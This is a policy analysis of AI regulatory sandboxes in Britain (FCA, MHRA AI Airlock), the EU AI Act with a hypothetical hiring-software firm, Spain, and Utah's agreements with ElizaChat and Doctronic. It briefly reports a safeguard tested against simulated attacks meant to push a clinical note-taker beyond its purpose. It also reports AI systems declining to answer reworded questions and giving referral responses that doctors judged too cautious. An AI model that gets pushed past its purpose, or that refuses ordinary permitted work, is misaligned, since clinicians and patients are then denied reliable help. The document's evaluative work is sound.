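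AI Live Testing attracts larger companies. Its second cohort includes Barclays, Lloyds Banking Group, UBS and the credit-reference company Experian, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* (2026). They are working on credit scoring, money-laundering detection, investor support and payments by AI agents. The tests run from April to the end of 2026, according to Financial IT's *FCA Announces Second Cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026).

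The FCA (2026) has promised a report on good and poor practice in financial AI later in the year, and its full evaluation of the cohort is due in 2027. If it follows its approach from 2017, other firms will learn which methods failed but not who used them. That would protect participants, but customers of a bank with a poor result would not find out about it.

### What the AI Airlock tested

The MHRA's sandbox, the AI Airlock, is mainly a way to find weak points in the rules. British device law developed around products that behave the same way every time, and the MHRA wanted to see where the law fits AI badly. A maker brings a product that raises a difficult regulatory question, and the maker and the MHRA design a test to explore it.

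About 40 organisations applied to the pilot in autumn 2024, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The MHRA chose five. One became insolvent, and the other four finished testing in March 2025. Participants signed terms of engagement that were not legally binding. The two supervising boards had members from the MHRA, hospitals, universities and other public bodies, all of whom had to sign confidentiality agreements.

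Tests took place in three settings. In simulations, experts worked through a problem in a workshop. The MHRA did not record the workshops, so that people would speak freely. Virtual tests ran the software on real or artificial data. In real-world tests, staff used the software in a setting such as a hospital, but its output did not affect decisions about patients.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about treatment by looking up passages in official British guidelines and writing its answers from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The concern was that it might hallucinate, or give plausible answers that are false or unsupported. Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which, and reviewers checked 436 answers from each. The reviewers found no hallucinations from SmartGuideline and 23 (5.3%) from ChatGPT.

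The product could still invent answers occasionally, even though the test found none. If its true hallucination rate were p, the chance of 436 clean answers in a row would be (1 − p)^436. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.7%, so the test is compatible with up to about one invented answer in 145. In a busy health service, that could be many answers. The MHRA similarly recommends monitoring after release, because tests before sale may miss rare errors.

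The safeguards also caused an early version of SmartGuideline to leave 8.5% of questions unanswered. The later version reduced this to 1.1%, but small changes of wording could still prevent it from answering. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

Philips tested AutoImpression, which drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report, to find out whether a language model could create realistic test data and score the results. Philips generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports and had a language model score the summaries from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and other qualities. Two radiologists then reviewed 70 of the summaries. Between them, they agreed with the model's accuracy scores 75% of the time and its completeness scores 65% of the time. The model tended to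 give higher scores to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones.

Philips also planted errors in 200 reports to see whether the model would notice them, but the MHRA's account does not include how many it caught. There was no time to test AutoImpression's own clinical accuracy. Another flaw the MHRA lists is that the language model Philips used had been trained partly on the hospital records that the artificial reports were based on. This may have given the model an unfair advantage.

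OncoFlow makes software that prepares cancer cases for meetings of specialists. The software extracts facts from medical reports and matches the patient to treatment guidelines. OncoFlow tested whether a system that is easier to explain has to perform worse. On breast cancer reports from a London hospital trust, a simple system of fixed rules did badly, while the best language model extracted information with up to 90% accuracy. The hallucination rate was 3.4%. When the software failed to find the relevant guideline, it risked making a confident but unsupported suggestion, so OncoFlow had it flag uncertain cases for a person to check. In a survey of 16 clinicians, only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation given without any reasoning.

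The remaining product, FAMOS from Newton's Tree, monitors other companies' medical AI after release. It looks for drift, a change in performance that can occur when a hospital starts seeing different patients or buys a new scanner. It also tracks how often staff agree with the AI, because too much agreement may mean they have stopped checking its results. Newton's Tree tried FAMOS with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. Agreement with the AI rose in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds.

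The MHRA's report calls the Glasgow pattern over-reliance, but the evidence for this is weak. The four readers there were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three experienced radiographers and one trainee, all working office hours. The test can't separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness, and the report acknowledges that a single reader could have caused the trend. Trainees might also have agreed more often because they were learning from software that was usually right. The analysis was still under way when the MHRA published it, and the project had no established way to decide how much agreement is too much.

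The makers of all four products played a large part in producing the evidence. The MHRA helped design the tests but did not review the makers' technical files or see the test datasets. It considered this appropriate because it was exploring regulatory questions, not judging whether the products met the law. The makers could also predict some results. When AutoMedica calculated how many answers it needed, it assumed from earlier work that the hallucination rate would be zero for SmartGuideline and about 5% for ChatGPT. A firm with results like those has good reason to want a public test, just as developers with high scores publish first in the unraveling argument.

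### The second phase and what the MHRA learned

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications. Only three had virtual and real-world tests. The other four went through only workshops, so their results are mostly expert opinion. The table draws on the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Product | What it does | Main question | Setting |
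|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes from medical consultations | When does note-taking turn into medical advice? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Supports and monitors people losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Workshop |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises a patient's hospital stay at discharge | How should updates and monitoring work together? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
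| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye diseases | How can a maker monitor performance when patients are few? | Workshop |
| DeepX AI | Helps decide which skin lesions need urgent attention | How can monitoring detect bias between skin tones? | Workshop |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy are suitable? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should one judge AI that sees more than people do? | Workshop |

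Hospitals and surgeries already use TORTUS. Its maker sells it as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which a maker can certify without outside approval. If the software starts to suggest diagnoses, it may belong in a higher class. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the maker reports testing a filter that removes invented content. The filter cut the share of text passages that went beyond the product's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in virtual tests, and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real consultations.

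Those percentages look small because they count passages, and a note contains many passages. The MHRA reports signs of content beyond the intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without the safeguards and 20% with them. The two sets of figures are consistent if a typical note has about 17 passages and the errors occur at random, since 1 − (1 − 0.029)^17 is about 39% and 1 − (1 − 0.013)^17 is about 20%. A regulator who saw only the passage figures might have thought the problem was negligible.

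A second safeguard blocks instructions meant to push the software beyond its purpose. It worked well against simulated attacks but had no significant effect in real use, because users hardly ever attacked the system. The MHRA concludes that makers risk preparing for rare conditions while missing the ordinary variation of clinical work. Workshop participants also worried that clinicians would check the notes less carefully as they came to trust them, which would weaken the main protection against the remaining errors.

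Octopath's results showed a problem with the usual way of scoring AI against experts. The tool reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If the pathologists' count is treated as correct, each genuine extra detection is scored as a false alarm. PANProfiler's maker compared two versions of its software and found that the newer one performed better without any change in purpose or risk. Existing guidance was unclear on whether such an improvement needs new approval, which might lead makers to delay useful updates.

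One answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker and the body that approves its device agree in advance on permitted updates and the tests each must pass. British law didn't formally provide for such plans during the second phase, but a draft regulation that did appeared while the MHRA was writing its report. The draft provision covers only devices that need outside approval, so it would not help Class I products such as TORTUS. The Airlock's findings may have prompted the change, but the timing doesn't prove it, because other countries were developing similar plans.

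The pilot also produced 40 recommendations, but firms are still waiting for much of the resulting guidance. The research agency Woodnewton, which evaluated the second phase for the MHRA, found that participants valued the open discussion and that their most consistent concern was the lack of clearer guidance and policy change. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026, with more emphasis on turning findings into rules.

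### Live use in London hospitals

In June 2026 the MHRA announced a separate sandbox, London Region I, run with NHS England's London region and three local innovation networks. Up to 10 makers will use their AI devices in live clinical settings under MHRA oversight, according to the MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*. The aim is to gather evidence of safety and benefit that could speed up the devices' wider use in the health service.

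The Airlock deliberately kept its tests away from patient care, and "real-world testing" in its second phase meant using past or artificial data. Live use can show how staff and patients respond to a device, including whether clinicians stop checking it, but a fault could harm a patient. The terms for stopping a test and publishing a bad result therefore matter more in London than they did in the Airlock, and the MHRA's announcement does not set them out.

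### Whether a bad result can hurt the firm

The main danger to a firm in the FCA's sandbox comes from the regulator itself, which receives the final report and also decides whether a firm with a restricted authorisation gets a full one. A no enforcement action letter protects the firm from discipline over the agreed test, but it doesn't guarantee a licence or remove the firm's liability to its customers. Early experience was reassuring, since most firms with a restricted authorisation got a full one after their tests. The FCA also described results without naming firms, so participants had less to fear from competitors and the press.

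The MHRA has so far seen less of the evidence but has published much more of it. It released the results for all four pilot products under their makers' names, including OncoFlow's hallucination rate and SmartGuideline's failures to answer. Hospitals choosing between products can read these figures, and so can competitors' sales staff. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) softens the effect by calling the results a snapshot of continuing work. The Philips chapter opens with a disclaimer that the findings do not imply any defect in the product. In the second phase, the makers wrote their own case studies, which gave them more control over how bad results were presented.

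Device makers in the Airlock have less formal protection than firms with an FCA letter. The pilot report contains no promise to withhold enforcement and no protection from fines like that in the EU AI Act. Ordinary device law still applies, including the duty to report incorrect diagnostic results. The weaker protection matters little for an early prototype such as AutoImpression, because Philips can fix problems before selling it.

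TORTUS took a bigger risk because it published evidence that its product, already in use, sometimes goes beyond the intended purpose on which its Class I status depends. If the MHRA moved the product to a higher class, TORTUS would need outside approval, which it has so far done without. The MHRA states that the case studies are not its policy and that makers are responsible for keeping their products within their intended purpose.

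## The EU AI Act's sandboxes and Spain's trial

The EU's AI Act protects firms in its sandboxes from some fines, whereas makers of medical AI who joined Britain's AI Airlock had no formal protection if a test went badly. The Act also requires every member state to set up a sandbox, or share one with other countries, by August 2, 2027. Spain opened a trial in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems.

Article 57 of the Act creates the sandboxes and sets out what participants gain and risk. Article 58 covers admission and day-to-day running, Article 59 the reuse of personal data, and Article 60 live tests outside a sandbox. Article 78 requires officials to keep what they learn confidential.

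Querco, an invented company, illustrates how these rules fit together. It has 30 staff, annual sales of €4 million and software that ranks job applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk. Before selling the software, Querco will have to show that it meets requirements including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Its engineers have noticed that the software marks down applicants with career gaps. Many of those applicants are mothers, and Querco doesn't know how large a difference between men's and women's rankings the Act allows.

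### From the application to a live test

Querco applies to its national competent authority with a form that describes the company and the project. The European Commission's December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), sets out the procedure. A system is eligible if it is not yet on sale or its maker is about to modify it substantially. The authority then considers why the firm needs a sandbox, how much regulators and the rest of the industry would learn, the public interest, how mature the proposal is and how innovative the system is. Querco has a good case because other makers of hiring software face the same question about bias.

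*Article 58* of the amended law, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the authority to reply to applicants within three months. Small firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. Under the draft, larger companies may have to pay a fee, and rejected applicants can appeal.

Querco and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan, which has an end date and lists the legal requirements under examination. Where the risks call for it, the plan also includes safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Querco must identify, as well as it can, which information in the plan is confidential.

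Querco then tests its software on 2,000 old applications, half of them from women. The software shortlists 300 men and 210 women, so a woman's chance of selection is 70% of a man's. When the engineers stop the software from using career gaps, it shortlists 280 men and 252 women, and the ratio rises to 90%. The Act requires makers to look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination and to take appropriate measures against it, but it sets no numerical limit for such differences. The authority's opinion on whether 90% is good enough may be the most useful thing Querco gets from the sandbox.

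The old applications contain personal data that people supplied to get a job. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy and transport. The firm must also keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. Article 59 doesn't cover hiring software, so Querco needs a legal basis under the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR.

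The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asked the Commission in March 2026 to state explicitly that firms still need such a basis. The explanatory recitals of the final rules, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on the regulation, contain no such statement. A small firm could easily assume that admission to a sandbox is enough.

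Tests on old applications can't show how recruiters will use the rankings, so Querco needs a live test at an employer. It can run this test inside or outside the sandbox. If the test is inside, Article 58 requires Querco and the authority to agree on specific terms and on safeguards for the people affected.

Outside the sandbox, Article 60 requires Querco to send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last up to six months and be extended by up to six more. The people affected must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and Querco must make sure the employer can reverse or disregard the software's output. This route may be quicker, but Querco gets no exit report and no protection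 from fines.

### When a test goes badly

Querco's live test might show that recruiters approve almost every ranking without reading the applications, so any bias left in the software would directly affect hiring decisions. If this posed a significant risk to fundamental rights, Article 57 would require Querco to reduce it. If no effective remedy existed, the authority could suspend the test or Querco's participation, temporarily or permanently. It would then have to inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

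The draft also allows suspension if a firm breaches the sandbox plan or gives good reasons for wanting to stop. According to Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the final rules, suspension is compulsory when tests reveal serious and irreparable risks.

Querco would not be fined under the AI Act if it had kept to the plan and the terms of participation and followed the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers only administrative fines, so the authority could still order Querco to fix the software. It extends to fines under another law, such as the GDPR, only if the body that enforces that law actively supervised the project and gave guidance on how to comply. Querco would also remain fully liable under civil law, so an applicant who lost a job because of the test could sue it for damages.

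Protection from fines under the AI Act itself is worth little to a small company. The Act caps fines for breaking the high-risk requirements at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and small firms face whichever is lower. Querco's maximum is 3% of €4 million, or €120,000. If it expected a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the protection would be worth €12,000, which may not cover the staff time a sandbox takes.

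The GDPR caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators must keep fines proportionate and would be very unlikely to fine such a small company anything close to €20 million. Still, Querco faces a greater risk from the GDPR than from the AI Act, so it should ask for the data protection authority to take an active part from the start.

The high-risk duties were postponed in 2026 and will apply to hiring software from December 2, 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The protection also does less for a firm that finishes its tests before then, because those duties won't yet apply.

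The AI Act's sandboxes have no clear equivalent of the ban on using American pilots' reports for enforcement. Under the draft, if a market surveillance authority later investigates Querco's product and asks for information beyond the exit report, the sandbox authority must supply it. Querco's own test records could then help show that it knew about a bias and sold the software anyway. The public has a strong interest in that evidence, but the possibility of disclosure gives firms a reason to run their most worrying tests before they enter the sandbox, or not at all.

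### What the exit report proves

Querco can leave the sandbox with two documents, a written proof and an exit report. The written proof, which Querco has to request, lists the activities it successfully carried out. Under the draft, the proof also records which legal requirements the authority evaluated and whether Querco completed the project. The exit report adds the main regulatory questions, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents and lessons for others. Under the draft, the authority has two months to deliver the report.

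Neither document certifies that the software complies. Both can speed up official checks, but that matters little to Querco because the Act lets makers of hiring software assess their own compliance. Its product does not need approval from a notified body, an organisation officially authorised to check products before sale. The exit report would mainly help if a market surveillance authority asked questions later. A medical device maker that needs a notified body's approval could gain much more.

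The Commission has published the first harmonised standard for the Act, which covers the quality management system that every maker of a high-risk product needs. Firms that follow it are presumed to meet that requirement, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Sandboxes offer no such presumption, and Ahern had argued before the standard appeared that routes of this kind could make them less attractive. However, the standard covers only one of the Act's requirements, and a firm with an excellent quality management system may still not know whether a 90% selection ratio is acceptable.

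### Who sees the results

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it.

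The article still allows national authorities to exchange information with each other and with the Commission, and to issue warnings about dangerous products. They can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements.

The firm has the most control over the exit report. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, from ai-act-law.eu, gives the text of Article 57 before the 2026 amendments. Under that text, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, may read the report only if the firm agrees. The report may be published only if both the firm and the authority explicitly agree. The table combines these rules with those in the December 2025 draft.

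| Who | What they can see | Does the firm have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox authority | Records of the project, and further information on request | No, once the firm has joined |
| Data protection authority | How the project uses personal data | No |
| Market surveillance authority | Further information about the system, on request | No |
| Commission and AI Board | The exit report | Yes |
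| AI Office | Notice of a suspension, and the authority's annual report | No |
| Public | The exit report | Yes |
| Public | Annual reports, and key findings that are not confidential | No |

The EDPS points out that public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents about high-risk systems from the competent authority. An equality body with doubts about Querco's software could therefore ask the authority for the software's documentation.

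Under the draft, as the last row of the table shows, the authority may publish key findings from an exit report, and it presumes that it can disclose anything the firm didn't mark as confidential in the sandbox plan. Querco writes the plan before the tests begin, so it can mark its source code as confidential but may not foresee that a test will reveal something valuable about its training data. A careful firm would mark whole categories of results as confidential in advance and ask to update the plan whenever the tests revealed something new, though any update needs the authority's consent.

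The EDPS also found the draft unclear on whether an authority could publish key findings after a firm had refused to publish the full report. This matters to a firm with a bad result because the findings could identify it without naming it. If Querco were the only maker of hiring software in its country's sandbox, readers would recognize it from a finding about "a system that ranks job applicants".

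### The new rules of 2026

The European Commission took comments on its draft until January 13, 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. It adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on November 10 and published it the next day. The recitals that Europalov reproduces differ from the draft in several ways.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Recitals of the final regulation |
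|---|---|---|
| Common templates | Authorities take them into account | Authorities apply them, and adjust them only where strictly necessary |
| Choice of participants | Includes the proposal's economic viability | Mention maturity but not economic viability |
| Fees for larger firms | In proportion to costs | Equal to the actual costs |
| Public bodies | No special terms on fees | Same terms as small firms |
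| Other regulators | Data protection authorities take part | Fundamental-rights bodies and others also take part where appropriate |
| Published exit reports | No rule on language | In an official EU language, preferably one that many firms understand |

Some of these changes match requests from the EDPS. It had warned that officials might find it complex or even impossible to judge whether a business proposal was economically viable, and noted that the Act contains no such test. It wanted sandbox authorities to consult bodies that protect fundamental rights, since a risk to those rights can lead to suspension. It also asked for the rules to make clear that authorities must tell the AI Office about temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. Newmoney reports that the final rules cover both, and that authorities must give their reasons without undue delay.

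The Commission was less receptive to the EDPS's suggestion of sandboxes for particular technologies. The EDPS suggested them because a fault such as a language model's tendency to invent facts appears in many industries. A sandbox for one industry may reveal only how the fault appears there and miss its cause. The final recitals mention sandboxes for particular sectors but not for particular technologies.

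The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the deadline for national sandboxes, originally August 2, 2026, by a year. Three of its provisions, which widen access to sandboxes and live testing, took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

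The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for start-ups, small firms and somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Under the original proposal, the sandbox was to operate from 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

This sandbox is for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Few small companies develop such models, so the priority rule may help fewer firms than it seems to. The sandbox could matter more as a place where large developers and the AI Office work through legal questions, although the law does not require the Office to open one.

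On December 4, 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a recommendation on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. The recommendation calls for clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable and how to protect intellectual property and confidential information, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and encourages cross-border sandboxes.

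According to Europalov, the recommendation isn't binding, and the Commission designed it for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. It therefore leaves Querco's position unchanged. Divissenko (2026) argues in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the recommendation could simplify regulation from the bottom up. Sandboxes under it can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, so regulators could use them to learn which rules firms can safely do without. The AI Act's sandboxes instead test whether a product can meet the existing rules.

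### Spain's trial

Spain created its sandbox by Royal Decree 817/2023 of November 8, 2023, about seven months before the EU adopted the AI Act, to test the draft law's requirements. Officials chose participants based on criteria such as technical novelty, social impact and product maturity. Participants applied the requirements to their own systems and assessed their own compliance, with guidance from officials. The decree promised permanent confidentiality for the information they provided.

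The sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In December 2025 the Spanish authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, drawing on experience from the sandbox.

These guidelines are the trial's main public product. They let firms that never took part benefit from the work, which matters when a sandbox has only 12 places. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of that size each year, they would admit only 324 systems annually.

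Unlike Spain, Britain's MHRA named the makers when it published their results. Other firms can learn from Spain's guidelines how to meet a requirement, but customers can't find out from them which of the 12 systems had trouble meeting it. Permanent confidentiality probably made firms more willing to show officials their weaknesses, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the advice worked in the cases it was based on.

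The trial is better evidence that officials can learn from a sandbox than that a sandbox makes products safer. Officials had to turn general legal requirements into instructions an engineer could follow, and working with real products must have shown them where the text was unclear. But the participants assessed themselves, and the trial had no comparison group of similar firms working alone. It therefore can't show whether the 12 systems were fairer or more accurate than they would have been without the sandbox.

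### Will countries be ready, and will firms come?

Ahern sees three problems for the Act's sandboxes. Countries may lack the capacity to run them, may interpret the Act differently, and may have little to offer that firms want.

Figures from 2025 support the first concern. In August 2025, Ahern found one working sandbox, Spain's. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced plans, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. These figures add up to 26, so one member state is missing. The Service also warned that some authorities might receive more resources than others, and that countries had to design their sandboxes and train staff without the Commission's detailed rules. Those rules arrived less than nine months before the new deadline.

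Spain took at least 13 months after its decree to open its sandbox. A country that moved at the same speed would have needed its own legislation by about July 2026 to meet the August 2027 deadline.

A government that had announced nothing in 2025 may still have been preparing, and it has since had another year. Small countries can also meet their obligation by joining a shared sandbox. Ahern lists 19 member states, about 70% of the total, with sandboxes for financial technology, so many governments have some relevant experience. However, those sandboxes deal with one industry, and an AI authority may have to advise on uses as different as hiring software and exam grading.

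The sandboxes' weak appeal to firms may be harder to fix. Ahern points to worries about confidentiality, the lack of any power to relax the rules, and the absence of a presumption of conformity. Querco's case supports much of this. Its protection from AI Act fines is worth little, no notified body will read its exit report, and an investigator could later obtain its test records.

Timing is a further problem. If Querco applied on August 2, 2027, its authority could take until November 2 to accept it. With one month to agree the plan, six months of tests and two months for the exit report, Querco would then finish on August 2, 2028, eight months after the high-risk duties began.

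A rival that skipped the sandbox could launch before December 2, 2027. Under the transitional rule that Legal 500 describes, high-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The rival could therefore sell its software to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, perhaps for years. This gives firms a reason to launch early, and those that wait for a sandbox place could miss the deadline.

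British experience suggests that firms may apply anyway. The AI Airlock and the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox both drew far more applicants than they admitted, although taking part in either does not count as product approval. Advice from the regulator, useful contacts and publicity seem to be enough for some firms. But both regulators were well known to their industries, while several EU countries have had to build an AI authority almost from nothing. Strong demand for a few dozen places also doesn't mean that most makers of high-risk systems would want one.

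Firms may also shop around for the laxest country, a practice Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. Any provider within the Act's scope can apply to any national sandbox, and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, participation must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. An exit report from a lenient authority would therefore have the same formal weight as one from a strict authority. The Commission's common templates and selection criteria should make the paperwork more uniform, but two officials could still judge a 90% selection ratio differently.

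Arbitrage was hardly possible in 2025, when Spain's sandbox was the only one running. Once there are more, a firm's gain from choosing a lax one will be limited, because no national authority can waive the Act's requirements or certify that a product meets them, and a market surveillance authority elsewhere can still investigate the product. These same limits make sandboxes unattractive. Giving participants a presumption of conformity would probably lead more firms to apply, but it would also give them a much stronger reason to look for the most lenient authority. Under the present rules, Querco would do better to choose the sandbox that could admit it soonest.

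## Utah's regulatory agreements and the proposed federal sandbox

An EU sandbox can help a firm follow the AI Act but can't excuse it from the Act's requirements. Utah goes further by waiving state rules for individual companies, which in return test their products under agreed conditions and report the results. The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would let companies seek exemptions from US federal rules.

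### What Utah offers and what it asks for

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. A company in any industry can apply for relief if a state rule stands in the way of its AI product, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign, so the Division of Professional Licensing can usually veto relief for medical products.

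The resulting contract, a regulatory mitigation agreement, can suspend a rule or reduce the consequences of breaking it. According to the National Law Review, its terms can include restitution to users, civil fines and a cure period, which is time to fix a violation. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The relief covers only enforcement by state agencies, so federal law still applies and injured users can still sue.

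Participants report to the office every month, and state law requires the office to audit them. The office has four staff members, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, so this is a lot of work for them.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes its agreements, so anyone can see what a company has to report. It is less clear whether the reports themselves are public. According to the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract with a health company despite its title, the state's public-records law may require the office to release documents it holds. The office promises to classify Doctronic's application as a protected record, but not the monthly reports. If a report contained a trade secret, Doctronic would have to rely on the general exceptions in the records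 law. Even the promise about the application protects less than it seems to, because the published contract includes Doctronic's ten-page proposal.

### A school chatbot and the law that followed

The office signed its first agreement on December 2, 2024, with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose chatbot helps school students deal with stress and emotions. Utah requires a licence to practise mental health therapy, and a chatbot's conversation with a distressed teenager can easily become therapy. The agreement gives ElizaChat 30 days to correct such lapses, according to TechBuzz News (2024). The company must also connect those users with licensed therapists and alert a trusted adult in severe cases.

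The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page lists further safeguards, including parental consent, limits on topics and a gradual rollout across school districts. The office wants to learn how well the app recognises students at risk and how reliably it refers them to a professional, but its page gives no figures for either. By March 2026, ElizaChat was working with school districts in five states, according to Utah Business (2026). This shows demand for the app, but not that it recognises students at risk.

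In March 2025 Utah passed HB 452, a law on mental-health chatbots. It restricts what companies may do with users' personal information and requires chatbots to make certain disclosures (bill summary, Utah Legislature, 2025). According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, fines run up to $2,500 per violation, but a company has a defence if it filed a written policy with the state, followed it and kept records on matters such as its models and training data. Like Utah's regulatory agreements, this defence offers leniency in return for information, but it is permanent and open to every chatbot company.

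HB 452 came less than four months after the ElizaChat agreement, too soon for the pilot's results to have shaped it much. The office's talks with health providers, mental health companies and start-ups probably had more influence. Those talks began soon after the office opened, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*.

### An AI system that renews prescriptions

The Doctronic agreement, signed in October 2025 and announced in January 2026, allows an AI system to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has written. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of dispensed drugs, and the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It may not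 start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

Utah normally reserves decisions about prescription renewals for licensed professionals. During the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the second promise.

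Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Under the original contract, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review each renewal afterwards, and after that they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance (0.999^250) of seeing none in the first 250, so a first phase without mistakes would be weak evidence that the AI doesn't make rare ones.

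The office has since tightened this rule, and doctors must now approve the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs in advance. Under the original terms, 250 uneventful renewals of allergy pills could have counted towards looser supervision of blood thinners.

Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must include a random sample of cases with identifying details removed, and report any harm it learns of. The contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum score.

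According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after launch. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between the AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

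In results published by October 2026, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the remaining cases, the AI's response was that more information was needed, and doctors considered 31% of those responses too cautious.

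Out of every 100 requests, the AI and the doctors agreed on about 85. In about nine, the AI was more cautious than the doctors, and in six or seven it recommended a renewal that the doctor did not support. These six or seven matter most, because in the second phase such renewals would go to a pharmacy before a doctor saw them. They weren't necessarily dangerous, and two doctors might disagree just as often, but the published rates include no comparison between doctors. Origo also cautions that the results come from a limited number of cases and from the participating doctors' own reports.

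### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had gone live, and called for its immediate suspension in a letter of April 20, 2026. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. According to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, researchers at Harvard Law School and commentators in the *New England Journal of Medicine* have made a similar point and would limit autonomous AI to clearly defined, low-risk situations.

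The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals, but pointed out that its role is advisory. They also complained that the board had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting.

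This answered the board's worry about the first phase, but not about the later ones, when the AI would renew prescriptions without prior approval. It also didn't explain why the state had left the board out, even though Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the board.

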